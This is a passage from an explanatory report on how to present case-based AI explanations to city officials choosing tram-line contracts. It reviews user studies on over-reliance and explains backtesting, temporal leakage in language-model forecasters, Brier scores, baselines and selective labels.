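*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) uses stories about automated decisions that went against somebody, such as a refused loan. In one, an insurer denies a driver, Sarah, its cheapest premium and tells her about Claire, an earlier customer with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. Other versions explained the decision by the weight of each factor, by the changes that would have reversed it, or by statistics for people of the same age or occupation.

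In an online experiment with 325 people, each participant saw only one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. In a second experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant. They rated the case explanation lower, most consistently when compared with the one that listed what would have reversed the decision. The low rating therefore depended mainly on being able to compare styles, which an official cannot do if the system offers only one.

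The researchers also interviewed 19 people. One noticed the problem of hidden conditions without any training, and objected to an explanation by a single past case because "there could've been other influencing factors".

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to each rate the fairness of six of the reoffending predictions described earlier. Participants rated the case explanation, usually a count of identical past defendants, less fair than two of the other three styles. These differences appeared only after the researchers adjusted for people's existing attitudes, and even then they fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.06 and 0.08, where the usual threshold is 0.05).

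One participant complained that the system had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. This is a good objection, because for 24% of the test data, between 45% and 55% of the identical defendants matched the prediction, so the cases gave almost no support to either answer. A low rating can mean that an explanation worked, because it showed people how weak the evidence was. The tram system offers even fewer cases for comparison, with only five lines.

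Neither study measured whether people made better decisions. Their participants were also judging how a system had treated a person, and some disliked the idea of comparing one person with others. That objection is unlikely to arise when the cases are projects such as tram lines.

### Whether people follow wrong advice

Two experiments that did look at decisions seem to disagree. *Evaluating XAI* (2021), by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, compared explanations by rules and by examples for a system that advises people on managing their diabetes. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance compared with no explanation. This is evidence that explanations can persuade people without helping them, but it doesn't show that cases are especially dangerous.

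*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result. Its 26 participants judged either whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography described. They first judged 16 people without help, then the same 16 with an AI prediction and an explanation, thinking aloud as they went. For half of these, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, it showed the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

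The feature explanations increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. The examples reduced over-reliance, and people using them did better than either people or the AI alone. They can't have done this by copying the nearest neighbour's true answer, which would have been right only about 60% of the time.

The experiment was small. Each participant made eight decisions with examples, and the AI was wrong on three, so the finding about over-reliance is based on 78 decisions split between two tasks. The participants were also unusual, since 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature explanations at helping people judge when to rely on an AI.

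### Four ways to lay out a case

*Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) compared four layouts for the same task. A system predicted whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their sex, build, drinks, meal and time in the pub. The researchers analysed ratings from 89 participants, who each saw 12 predictions. One layout showed only the most similar past drinker. Two others added a comparison of that drinker with the new one, either in a table or in sentences. The last added the most similar drinker who had the opposite result.

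People rated the layout with the opposing case lowest for good information, convincingness and trust. It scored only about 0.4 points lower than the layout with the table on a five-point scale. The other three layouts did not differ significantly from one another.

Opposing cases may be worth showing even though participants liked that layout least. About half of the system's predictions were wrong, and nobody had told the participants this. Low trust in such a system is the correct response, so the layout may have served them best. The experiment can't settle this because it asked people to rate the explanations, not to judge whether each prediction was right. An earlier study by Doyle and co-authors, which Gates and colleagues summarise, found that opposing cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong, which is when an official most needs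 them.

The ratings were also no higher when participants could follow the search for the case through a series of questions. Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for systems whose similarity measures nobody can inspect. The result is worrying for a city, because it suggests readers may be just as satisfied with a case when they know nothing about how the system found it.

### Why the results differ

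The results conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. An explanation can lower people's opinion of a system while improving their decisions, and most of these experiments could detect only one of these effects.

The tasks differed too. Most adults have some idea of what a truck driver earns, and one of Chen and colleagues' participants relied on that idea to ignore a prediction. Participants without a strong view examined the explanation more closely, but if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to accept the prediction. An official who chooses a tram contract once in a career is more like these participants.

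The content of the cases probably mattered most. Claire's case shows only that one similar driver had an accident. The examples in the income task also included the AI's prediction for each similar person, so participants could see when it had been wrong about someone similar. In the pub experiment, participants saw a case that supported the prediction but nothing about how often the system was wrong.

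Layout also mattered. In the biography task, the feature explanation coloured words in the text, and one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading. The examples were separate from the biography, which let people form a view of the person first.

Finally, the AI in the income and biography tasks was wrong on six of the 16 people because the researchers had deliberately included more errors than it normally made. That gave participants many chances to gain by overruling it. Overruling a system that is right 95% of the time just as readily could do more harm than good.

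### Newer experiments on evidence

Of the two 2026 experiments with people discussed here, *Comparables XAI* tested past cases, for estimating house prices and salaries, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested documents. In the second experiment, 208 crowdworkers assessed claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen. One group also got a written explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got neither. For each of eight claims, participants chose to use the verdict or to do more research.

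Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. When asked what they had based their decisions on, they most often named the documents. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have used without them.

Three details bear on how a city should present its cases.

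People are more likely to read evidence when it is in front of them than when they have to follow a link. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that gave links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. The studies used different tasks, but the gap is large. Warren and colleagues suggest that in one of the earlier experiments the links may have helped mainly by looking credible. The name of a well-known tram line could likewise reassure an official who never opens its record.

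People may read a fluent summary instead of the documents. Among participants with no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

Figures can influence people even when they are uninformative. The study used claims chosen so that the model was right as often when its certainty was low as when it was high. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. Some also found documents more credible if they contained statistics, although they had not been told where the documents came from. A similarity score of 0.9 beside a tram line could have the same effect on an official who does not know how the system calculated it.

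None of the experiments in this section tested planners on a real project. Participants made quick judgments on small problems, whereas a city takes months to choose a contract and several people can object. The extra time and people could make over-reliance less likely, or each person could assume that somebody else has checked the cases. The advice below therefore combines findings from other tasks with ordinary reasoning about the tram figures.

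### What the official should see first

The official should write down an estimate before seeing the system's output. For the tram line, that means a preferred contract and an expected final cost, based on the project's own documents. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing*. Chen and colleagues report that in one study such steps made people better at judging when to rely on an AI, but people disliked the extra effort. They also point out that someone who has just stated a decision may be less inclined to follow the AI, which helps if the AI is wrong but hurts if it is right.

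The estimate is made from the inside view and will often be too optimistic, so the base rates should come next. An official who has written "5% over budget" and then reads that finished lines averaged 25% has a gap to explain. The individual cases come after the base rates, and the recommendation comes last.

If the screen opens with "four of the five most similar lines", the official has a success story in mind before learning that 20 of the 40 design-and-build contracts ended in success. If the figure for all 40 contracts comes first, the official sees the five lines as a small group drawn from a class in which half succeed. None of these experiments tested the order, so this argument rests on how the numbers relate to each other, but showing the larger group first takes no extra work.

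Warren and colleagues' pilot sessions give some support for putting the recommendation last. When the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, so they changed the question and added a five-minute time limit. A city has no reason to draw attention away from the evidence, so it can keep the original question and leave out the time limit.

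### Cases on both sides, with their differences

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed a more radical change, which he calls *evaluative AI*. The system lists the evidence for and against each option for the person to weigh, but gives no recommendation they could simply agree with. The tram system would show the official the nearest success and the nearest failure for design-and-build, then the same for separate contracts.

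This takes more work to read, and four cases may be too many. In the *Comparables XAI* experiment, people's errors rose when they used a fourth comparable. A reasonable compromise is to give the counts for both contracts, describe one success and one failure in full, and link to the other records. The pub experiment suggests that officials will like the screen less if it shows the failure, so a poor score in a satisfaction survey isn't a good reason for the city to remove that case.

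Each case also needs to show its differences from the new line beside its similarities. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, used paper prototypes of 12 forms of explanation to design AI systems with 32 members of the public. They list similar examples among the easiest forms to understand, because people naturally reason from one case to another. But they note that an example alone doesn't show which features to compare, and they recommend a side-by-side layout.

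In the pub experiment, adding a table of similarities made no significant difference, but two drinkers are easy to compare on five everyday features. Two tram lines are much harder to compare, and Gates and colleagues expect such help to matter more in complex fields. For a tram line, the differences that affect cost are the most useful. "That city had settled its station designs before signing, and ours has not" is more helpful than "Both lines are about 18 km long."

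The ease of understanding that Jin and colleagues describe carries a risk, because feeling that you understand a system isn't a reason to trust its forecast. They cite an experiment by Cai and co-authors with 1,150 users of an online drawing game in which a computer tried to recognise each sketch. Users who saw similar drawings felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable.

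### The system's record on the same lines

The examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment showed whether the AI had been right about each similar person. The city can do the same for forecasts by withholding each comparable's final cost from the system, having the system forecast it from other lines, and printing the forecast beside the real figure.

Suppose for simplicity that the system forecasts each of the five tram lines by averaging the overruns of the other four.

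| Similarity rank | Forecast from the other four | Actual overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 4% |
| 2 | 14% | 9% |
| 3 | 17% | −2% |
| 4 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 45% |

The forecasts are off by 16 percentage points on average, or about €145m on a €900m budget. The last row should worry the official most, because the system would have used four similar lines to predict a near-perfect result for the line that had the worst one.

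Hiding the real figure is essential. Chen and colleagues took their examples from the AI's own training data. Systems usually do better on cases they have learned from than on new ones, so showing such examples can make the system look more accurate than it is.

The city can't use a table this way to check whether design-and-build was the wrong advice for the fifth line, because nobody knows what that line would have cost with separate contracts.

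### The tram justification, rewritten

The version below replaces the tram system's one-sentence justification. It assumes the system chose the contract by counting successes and the city has made the checks described in the earlier sections.

> Of 40 design-and-build contracts that cities signed for tram lines, 20 succeeded, meaning the line finished within 10% of budget. Ten lines cost more, and cities cancelled the other ten. With separate contracts, 13 of 30 lines succeeded, and we found no cancelled lines. Among the five finished lines most similar to ours under each type of contract, four succeeded with design-and-build and three with separate contracts. The most similar design-and-build line finished 4% over budget, but that city had settled its station designs before signing, and ours has not. The most similar design-and-build line that failed finished 45% over, and 15 points of that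 came from a river bridge, which we do not need. Design-and-build succeeded on 18 of the 20 finished lines where utility companies had moved their pipes before the city signed, and on 2 of the 10 where they had not. Our gas company has not said when it will move its pipes. With design-and-build, we expect our line to cost about €1,070m, or 19% over budget. Forecasts made with a simpler method for the five similar lines missed by 16 points on average. The system recommends design-and-build because it had one more success among the similar lines. It did not take the pipes or the cancelled lines into account. These records do not show that either type of contract is better, and we recommend having the pipes moved before signing one.

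It takes about a minute to read, and every line gives the reader something to check.

| Line | What the reader can check |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the count includes cancelled lines, and whether four out of five is unusual for this contract |
| 2 | Whether both contracts went through the same search, and how small the gap is |
| 3 | The records of two particular lines, and whether the differences would change their results |
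| 4 | Whether the condition behind most of the successes holds here, by ringing the gas company |
| 5 | Whether the city can afford the likely cost, and how far to trust the estimate |
| 6 | Whether the cited lines produced the recommendation, by reversing their outcomes |
| 7 | Whether the conclusion follows from the first six lines |

The published version should name the two lines in the third paragraph and print their records directly underneath. It should also give counts such as "four of five" rather than percentages such as "80%", so that the reader can see there were five lines.

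The new statement no longer supports the system's recommendation. Some officials will find that unhelpful because they asked which contract to sign. If the council's agenda has room for only one paragraph, the city should print the fourth. It contains the largest difference in the records and the one thing the city can still change before it signs.

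## Testing the system on finished projects

The rewritten justification is more useful than the original, but it still concerns one tram line. A system can produce a persuasive page about one project even if most of its forecasts are wrong, and that project's outcome won't show whether the system is generally accurate. If the new line finishes within 10% of budget, that will be weak evidence, because 33 of the 60 lines in the case base did the same. Reversing the outcomes of the cited lines shows whether they affected the recommendation, but a system can pass that test and still forecast badly.

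The city can learn more by *backtesting*, which means running the system on past projects as if their outcomes were still unknown:

1. Choose past projects by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and count cancelled ones as failures.
2. Give the system only what the council knew on the day it approved each project.
3. Save the comparables, the forecast and the recommendation before anyone looks up the outcome.
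4. Compare the forecasts with the outcomes, and report every project.

Saving the comparables helps explain the errors. If an engineer who hasn't seen the outcomes judges most of the lists to be poor matches, the errors probably come from retrieval.

### Splitting the records by date

In the earlier examples, the system forecast one tram line's hidden outcome from all the other lines. That makes good use of 60 records, but it lets the system learn from lines that opened after the tested line was approved. Suppose two of the 60 lines opened each year from 1995 to 2024, and the city tests the system on a line that a council approved at the start of 2012 and that opened in 2018. Hiding that line leaves 59 possible comparables, but only 34 had opened when the council made its decision.

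Sigweni, Shepperd and Turchi (2016), in *Realistic Assessment of Software Effort Estimation Models*, used similar projects to forecast how much work each software project would take, first drawing on all the others and then only on those that had finished earlier. The mean error rose by 14% in a set of 77 projects, from 2,160 to 2,456 hours, and by 48% in a set of 406. Some of the increase may be due to having fewer cases, since the test by date started with only three, but a planner working at the time would also have had few. Sigweni and colleagues also cite a larger study by Lokan and Mendes that found no difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

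Their rule is still too loose for tram lines because it ordered the projects by completion date, so a forecast could use projects that finished after the tested one had begun. For the line approved in 2012, it would allow 46 comparables, including 12 that had not yet opened when the line was approved. A stricter rule accepts a comparable only if it opened before the council approved the tested line.

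Random splits cause another problem when records come in clusters. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) tested a model that predicts the removal of lines of computer code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.83 when the test lines came from different files than the training lines, but 0.72 when they came from a later period. Programmers often add lines to several files at once, and those lines tend to be kept or removed together. Three stages of one tram line could leak information in the same way if one is in the test set and the other two are in the case base. The model's score on later periods also varied from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cut-off dates, so a city should try several dates and report the spread.

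Someone also has to choose the similarity weights without using the test projects. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), another study of software projects, trained its models on the oldest 60% of tasks, used the next 20% for validation and tested on the newest 20%. The same split would divide the 60 tram lines into groups of 36, 12 and 12. A supplier could adjust the weights on the middle group, but if it tried ten settings on the newest 12 lines and reported the best result, it would be using the test lines to choose the weights.

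Twelve lines are very few. Even if the city skips the middle group and requires only that 20 lines had opened before each forecast, it can test the system on only the 28 lines that opened from 2011 onwards (assuming that all lines take six years). It will probably need to use records from other countries, which would also test whether the system works outside the places it was built for.

### Removing what people wrote later

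The completion report has to be removed, but other records can also contain later information. The street share column may describe the line as built, when the plan the council approved had fewer streets. The budget may be a later revision. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from finance. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

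Keeping later information out of a web search is harder. Paleka and colleagues limited one search to January–September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from January, that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October. When they searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The pages may have been old, but the search engine probably ranked them using later data. A search for tram lines with utility problems could likewise favour those that later became notorious. The safest remedy is a closed archive with reliable dates, searched by simple word matching or by an embedding model from the period.

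Software can help find documents that give away the outcome, but people need to check the results. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a language model graded how much each document revealed, and its grades matched human annotators' grades for 76% of 134 documents. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Even the choice of test projects can leak information. Paleka and colleagues imagine testing a forecaster in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the test date can infer that the answer is no. Similarly, a system can predict that a tram line was built quickly if its input shows that the line was approved in 2020 and has already opened. The city can avoid this by testing only on projects approved long enough ago that even slow ones would have finished.

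### Language models that remember the outcome

Removing documents doesn't help if the language model learned the outcome during training. A current model asked to forecast the cost of Edinburgh's trams as of 2004 was very likely trained on text that gives the final figure. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore later information fails because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from after the cut-off. It proposes checking the date of each claim in the model's reasoning instead. *TEMPO* (2026) trains models to reason only from what was known at the time, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three tasks, including predicting legal outcomes.

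The city could also test only on projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the limit. They consider it safer than the stated training cut-off, because developers don't guarantee that cut-off and models sometimes know about later events. Few tram lines will have opened since a current model's release, so the test would be very small.

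The city also cannot detect leakage by comparing scores before and after the cut-off. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' cut-offs. Four of the five did significantly better on the older of these questions, although they could not have memorised the answers. Models legitimately have more information about the period close to their cut-off, and this produces the same pattern as leakage.

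A partial memory can distort a test almost as much as a complete one. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way to the true outcome, and show that the squared error then falls by this share:

> reduction in squared error = w × (2 − w)

Suppose a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gives a tram line a 60% chance of success, and the line succeeds. The squared error is 0.16 (0.4 squared). If the outcome partly leaks through a vague memory of good press coverage, raising the forecast to 80%, halfway to certainty, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

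To measure the effect, they trained two copies of a model on news-style documents that were identical except that only one copy's set stated the outcomes. With 64 such documents per question, leakage reduced the average squared error by about 0.06 overall and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions. Famous, surprising overruns are therefore the worst test cases. Among commercial models, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 but no significant leakage in five others, though their method could have missed small effects.

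The cleanest test is to forecast results before they exist. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models rank 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while fundraising was still under way. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the amounts raised, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for human evaluators. A city would wait years for results on tram lines, rather than the weeks a Kickstarter campaign takes, but it can start this kind of test at little cost by saving a dated forecast for every line that councils approve from now on.

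### Scoring the forecasts

For forecasts given as probabilities, a standard measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared error:

> Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of projects, p is the forecast probability of success, and y is 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

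Suppose the city borrows records of 50 finished tram lines, of which 30 succeeded. For each line, the system finds that four of the five best matches succeeded, and gives an 80% chance of success. The obvious alternative is to ignore the comparables and give every line the case base's success rate of 33 out of 60, or 55%. (A strict test would recalculate this rate for each approval date.)

| Forecast for every line | Total for 30 successes | Total for 20 failures | Brier score |
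|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, from the comparables | 30 × 0.2² = 1.2 | 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 | 14 ÷ 50 = 0.28 |
| 55%, the base rate | 30 × 0.45² = 6.075 | 20 × 0.55² = 6.05 | 12.125 ÷ 50 = 0.2425 |

The comparables made the forecasts worse. Giving every line a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is better than the system's score. The system does worse because it is too confident, and each time it gives a line an 80% chance of success and the line fails, it scores 0.64.

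Fifty lines are enough to show that 80% is too high, since 30 or fewer successes would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests if the true success rate were 80%. The comparison with the base rate is less certain. The system would have done better than the base rate with 34 or more successes, which would happen in about 16% of tests of this size if the true success rate is 60%.

To do much better, a system has to separate good prospects from bad ones. Suppose another system gives 30 of the lines an 80% chance of success and the other 20 a 30% chance, and that 24 of the first group and six of the second succeed. The total is still 30 successes, but this system scores 0.18.

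Scores from different kinds of project aren't comparable. If 95% of road resurfacing jobs finish near budget, a forecaster who always says 95% will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about any particular road. A supplier can therefore advertise an excellent score by testing its system on jobs whose outcomes are easy to predict.

Cost forecasts need a different measure, and a simple one is the average error in percentage points of overrun. Dividing each error by the actual cost is a poor choice because it favors systems that underestimate, as Shepperd and MacDonell explain in *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (2012). If a project costs 10 and the estimate was 100, the error is 900%, but if it costs 100 and the estimate was 10, the error is only 90%.

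### What the system has to beat

Shepperd and MacDonell argue that a forecasting method should first beat random guessing, meaning taking the outcome of another project picked at random. They rechecked a comparison of two methods on 16 telecoms projects from an earlier paper that Shepperd had co-written. The method based on similar projects had a mean error of 331.6, compared with a median of 283.0 for random guessing. The other method, which moved estimates towards the average, did slightly worse than guessing too. The earlier paper missed this because it only compared the two methods with each other.

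However, random guessing is very easy to beat. The earlier forecasts for the five similar tram lines were off by 16 percentage points on average, while picking one of the other four overruns at random would be off by about 20. Those forecasts were plain averages that used no information about the line being forecast, so their smaller error doesn't show that similarity helped.

The city should therefore compare the system with three stronger baselines, starting with the **base rate**. If the system's forecasts aren't more accurate than the base rate, the comparables don't improve the forecast, even if they illustrate the recommendation well.

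The second is a **simple regression** on two or three features, such as length and street share. Shepperd and MacDonell cite a review of 20 studies of software projects in which nine favoured analogy, seven favoured regression and four found no difference, so the city can't assume that either will be more accurate. If the system uses a language model, the city should also test the plain average of the nearest neighbours. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) compared a language model with nearest neighbours and regression at predicting the results of new AI experiments from records of past ones. The language model beat both in all five settings, so the extra complexity can be worthwhile.

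The third is **experts without the system**, working from the same approval documents. Experts may also remember how a well-known line turned out, so the city should remove names or use forecasts that engineers wrote down at the time. *Predicting World Bank project outcome ratings* (Geli, Kraay and Nobakht, 2014) found that statistical models using early features of a project predicted its final rating better than the bank's own staff did during the work. But in a review of 15 software studies, also cited by Shepperd and MacDonell, five studies favoured experts, five favoured models and five found no difference.

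### Projects with no close comparable

An average score can hide the cases in which the system is least reliable. To check for this, the city could divide the 50 test lines by their distance from the nearest comparable, using a limit it set beforehand.

| Nearest comparable | Lines | Succeeded | System's score (80%) | Base rate's score (55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 35 | 25 | 0.211 | 0.231 |
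| Beyond the limit | 15 | 5 | 0.440 | 0.269 |

The system did slightly better than the base rate when it had a close comparable. When it had none, it still forecast an 80% chance of success, but only a third of those lines succeeded. The city could use the system's forecasts only for lines with a close comparable. But two more failures among the 35 lines would have removed the advantage in the first row, so the city should check it on new lines before relying on it.

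### Outcomes of the options nobody chose

Even an excellent score would not show that the system recommends the better contract. Suppose it gives design-and-build an 80% chance of success for a group of lines, and 80% of them succeed. If 90% would have succeeded with separate contracts, the system recommended the worse option despite its accurate forecast. Backtesting can't reveal this, because each line has a recorded outcome only for the contract it used. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that many prediction methods ignore how the decision affects the outcome.

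A system can at least give a forecast for each option. FutureSearch, for example, has forecast whether proposals would meet their goals with no donation, a partial donation and full funding. The difference between the forecasts indicates what the money would achieve, but each proposal receives only one level of funding, so only the forecast for that level can be checked against the outcome.

Unapproved projects have no outcome. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a label is a recorded outcome. The standard example, from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and co-authors, is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Medicine has an older version of the problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 1983. If doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, the accuracy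 of a quicker test among those patients can be misleading.

Suppose the councils behind the 50 borrowed tram lines also rejected 30 proposals. As with confidential records, the analyst can calculate only a range for the success rate of all 80, from 37.5% to 75%. The system's forecast of 80% is too high anywhere in that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the stronger assumptions the analyst needs to get a single figure. Among projects with the same recorded features, approval must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of project must have had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if councillors rejected a line because of something they knew about its contractor that was not in the file.

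Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Compare strict and lenient decision-makers.** Lakkaraju and co-authors use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others, so the lenient judges' cases include outcomes that stricter judges never see. This needs many similar cases per decision-maker. A national agency that approves hundreds of road schemes through regional offices might have enough, but a city with tram lines doesn't.
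- **Use agreement among experts.** De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. If every engineer would reject a line over an old mine, the system can treat it as a failure. The danger is that experts can all be wrong together. In simulations, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that a related approach worked best in every case except its known failure mode.
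- **Ask experts what would have happened.** *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose treatment decisions left their potential for recovery unknown. It scores these uncertain cases separately, because the experts' answers are informed guesses. Engineers could give similar opinions on how a finished tram line would have fared under the other contract.

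For contracts, the second and third remedies are the most practical, but both replace missing evidence with opinion. If the experts learned from the same lines as the system, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the system is right.

### When the system shapes its own records

The problem gets worse once the city and others follow the system's advice. Suppose the next 30 tram lines all use design-and-build because the system recommended it, and 15 succeed. The record for design-and-build becomes 35 successes in 60 projects, or 58%. Separate contracts stay at 13 in 30, or 43%, so the system continues to recommend design-and-build. If better maps of underground pipes had meanwhile raised the success rate of separate contracts to 70%, no record would show it.

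*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example of such a loop. A model decides which cases to accept and learns only from those. All the accepted cases turn out to be successes, so retraining pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, and no rejected case can correct it.

Forecasts can also change what counts as success. If the city raises its budget to the forecast €1,070m and the line costs exactly that, it will enter the case base as on budget instead of 19% over the earlier budget. The record should therefore include the budgets from both before and after the forecast.

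The record of each finished project should also include what the system recommended, whether the city followed the advice and, if not, why. Analysts can then test the system separately on lines where officials chose the contract without its advice or overruled it. Those lines won't be a random sample, but they may be the only new evidence about the contract that the system doesn't recommend.
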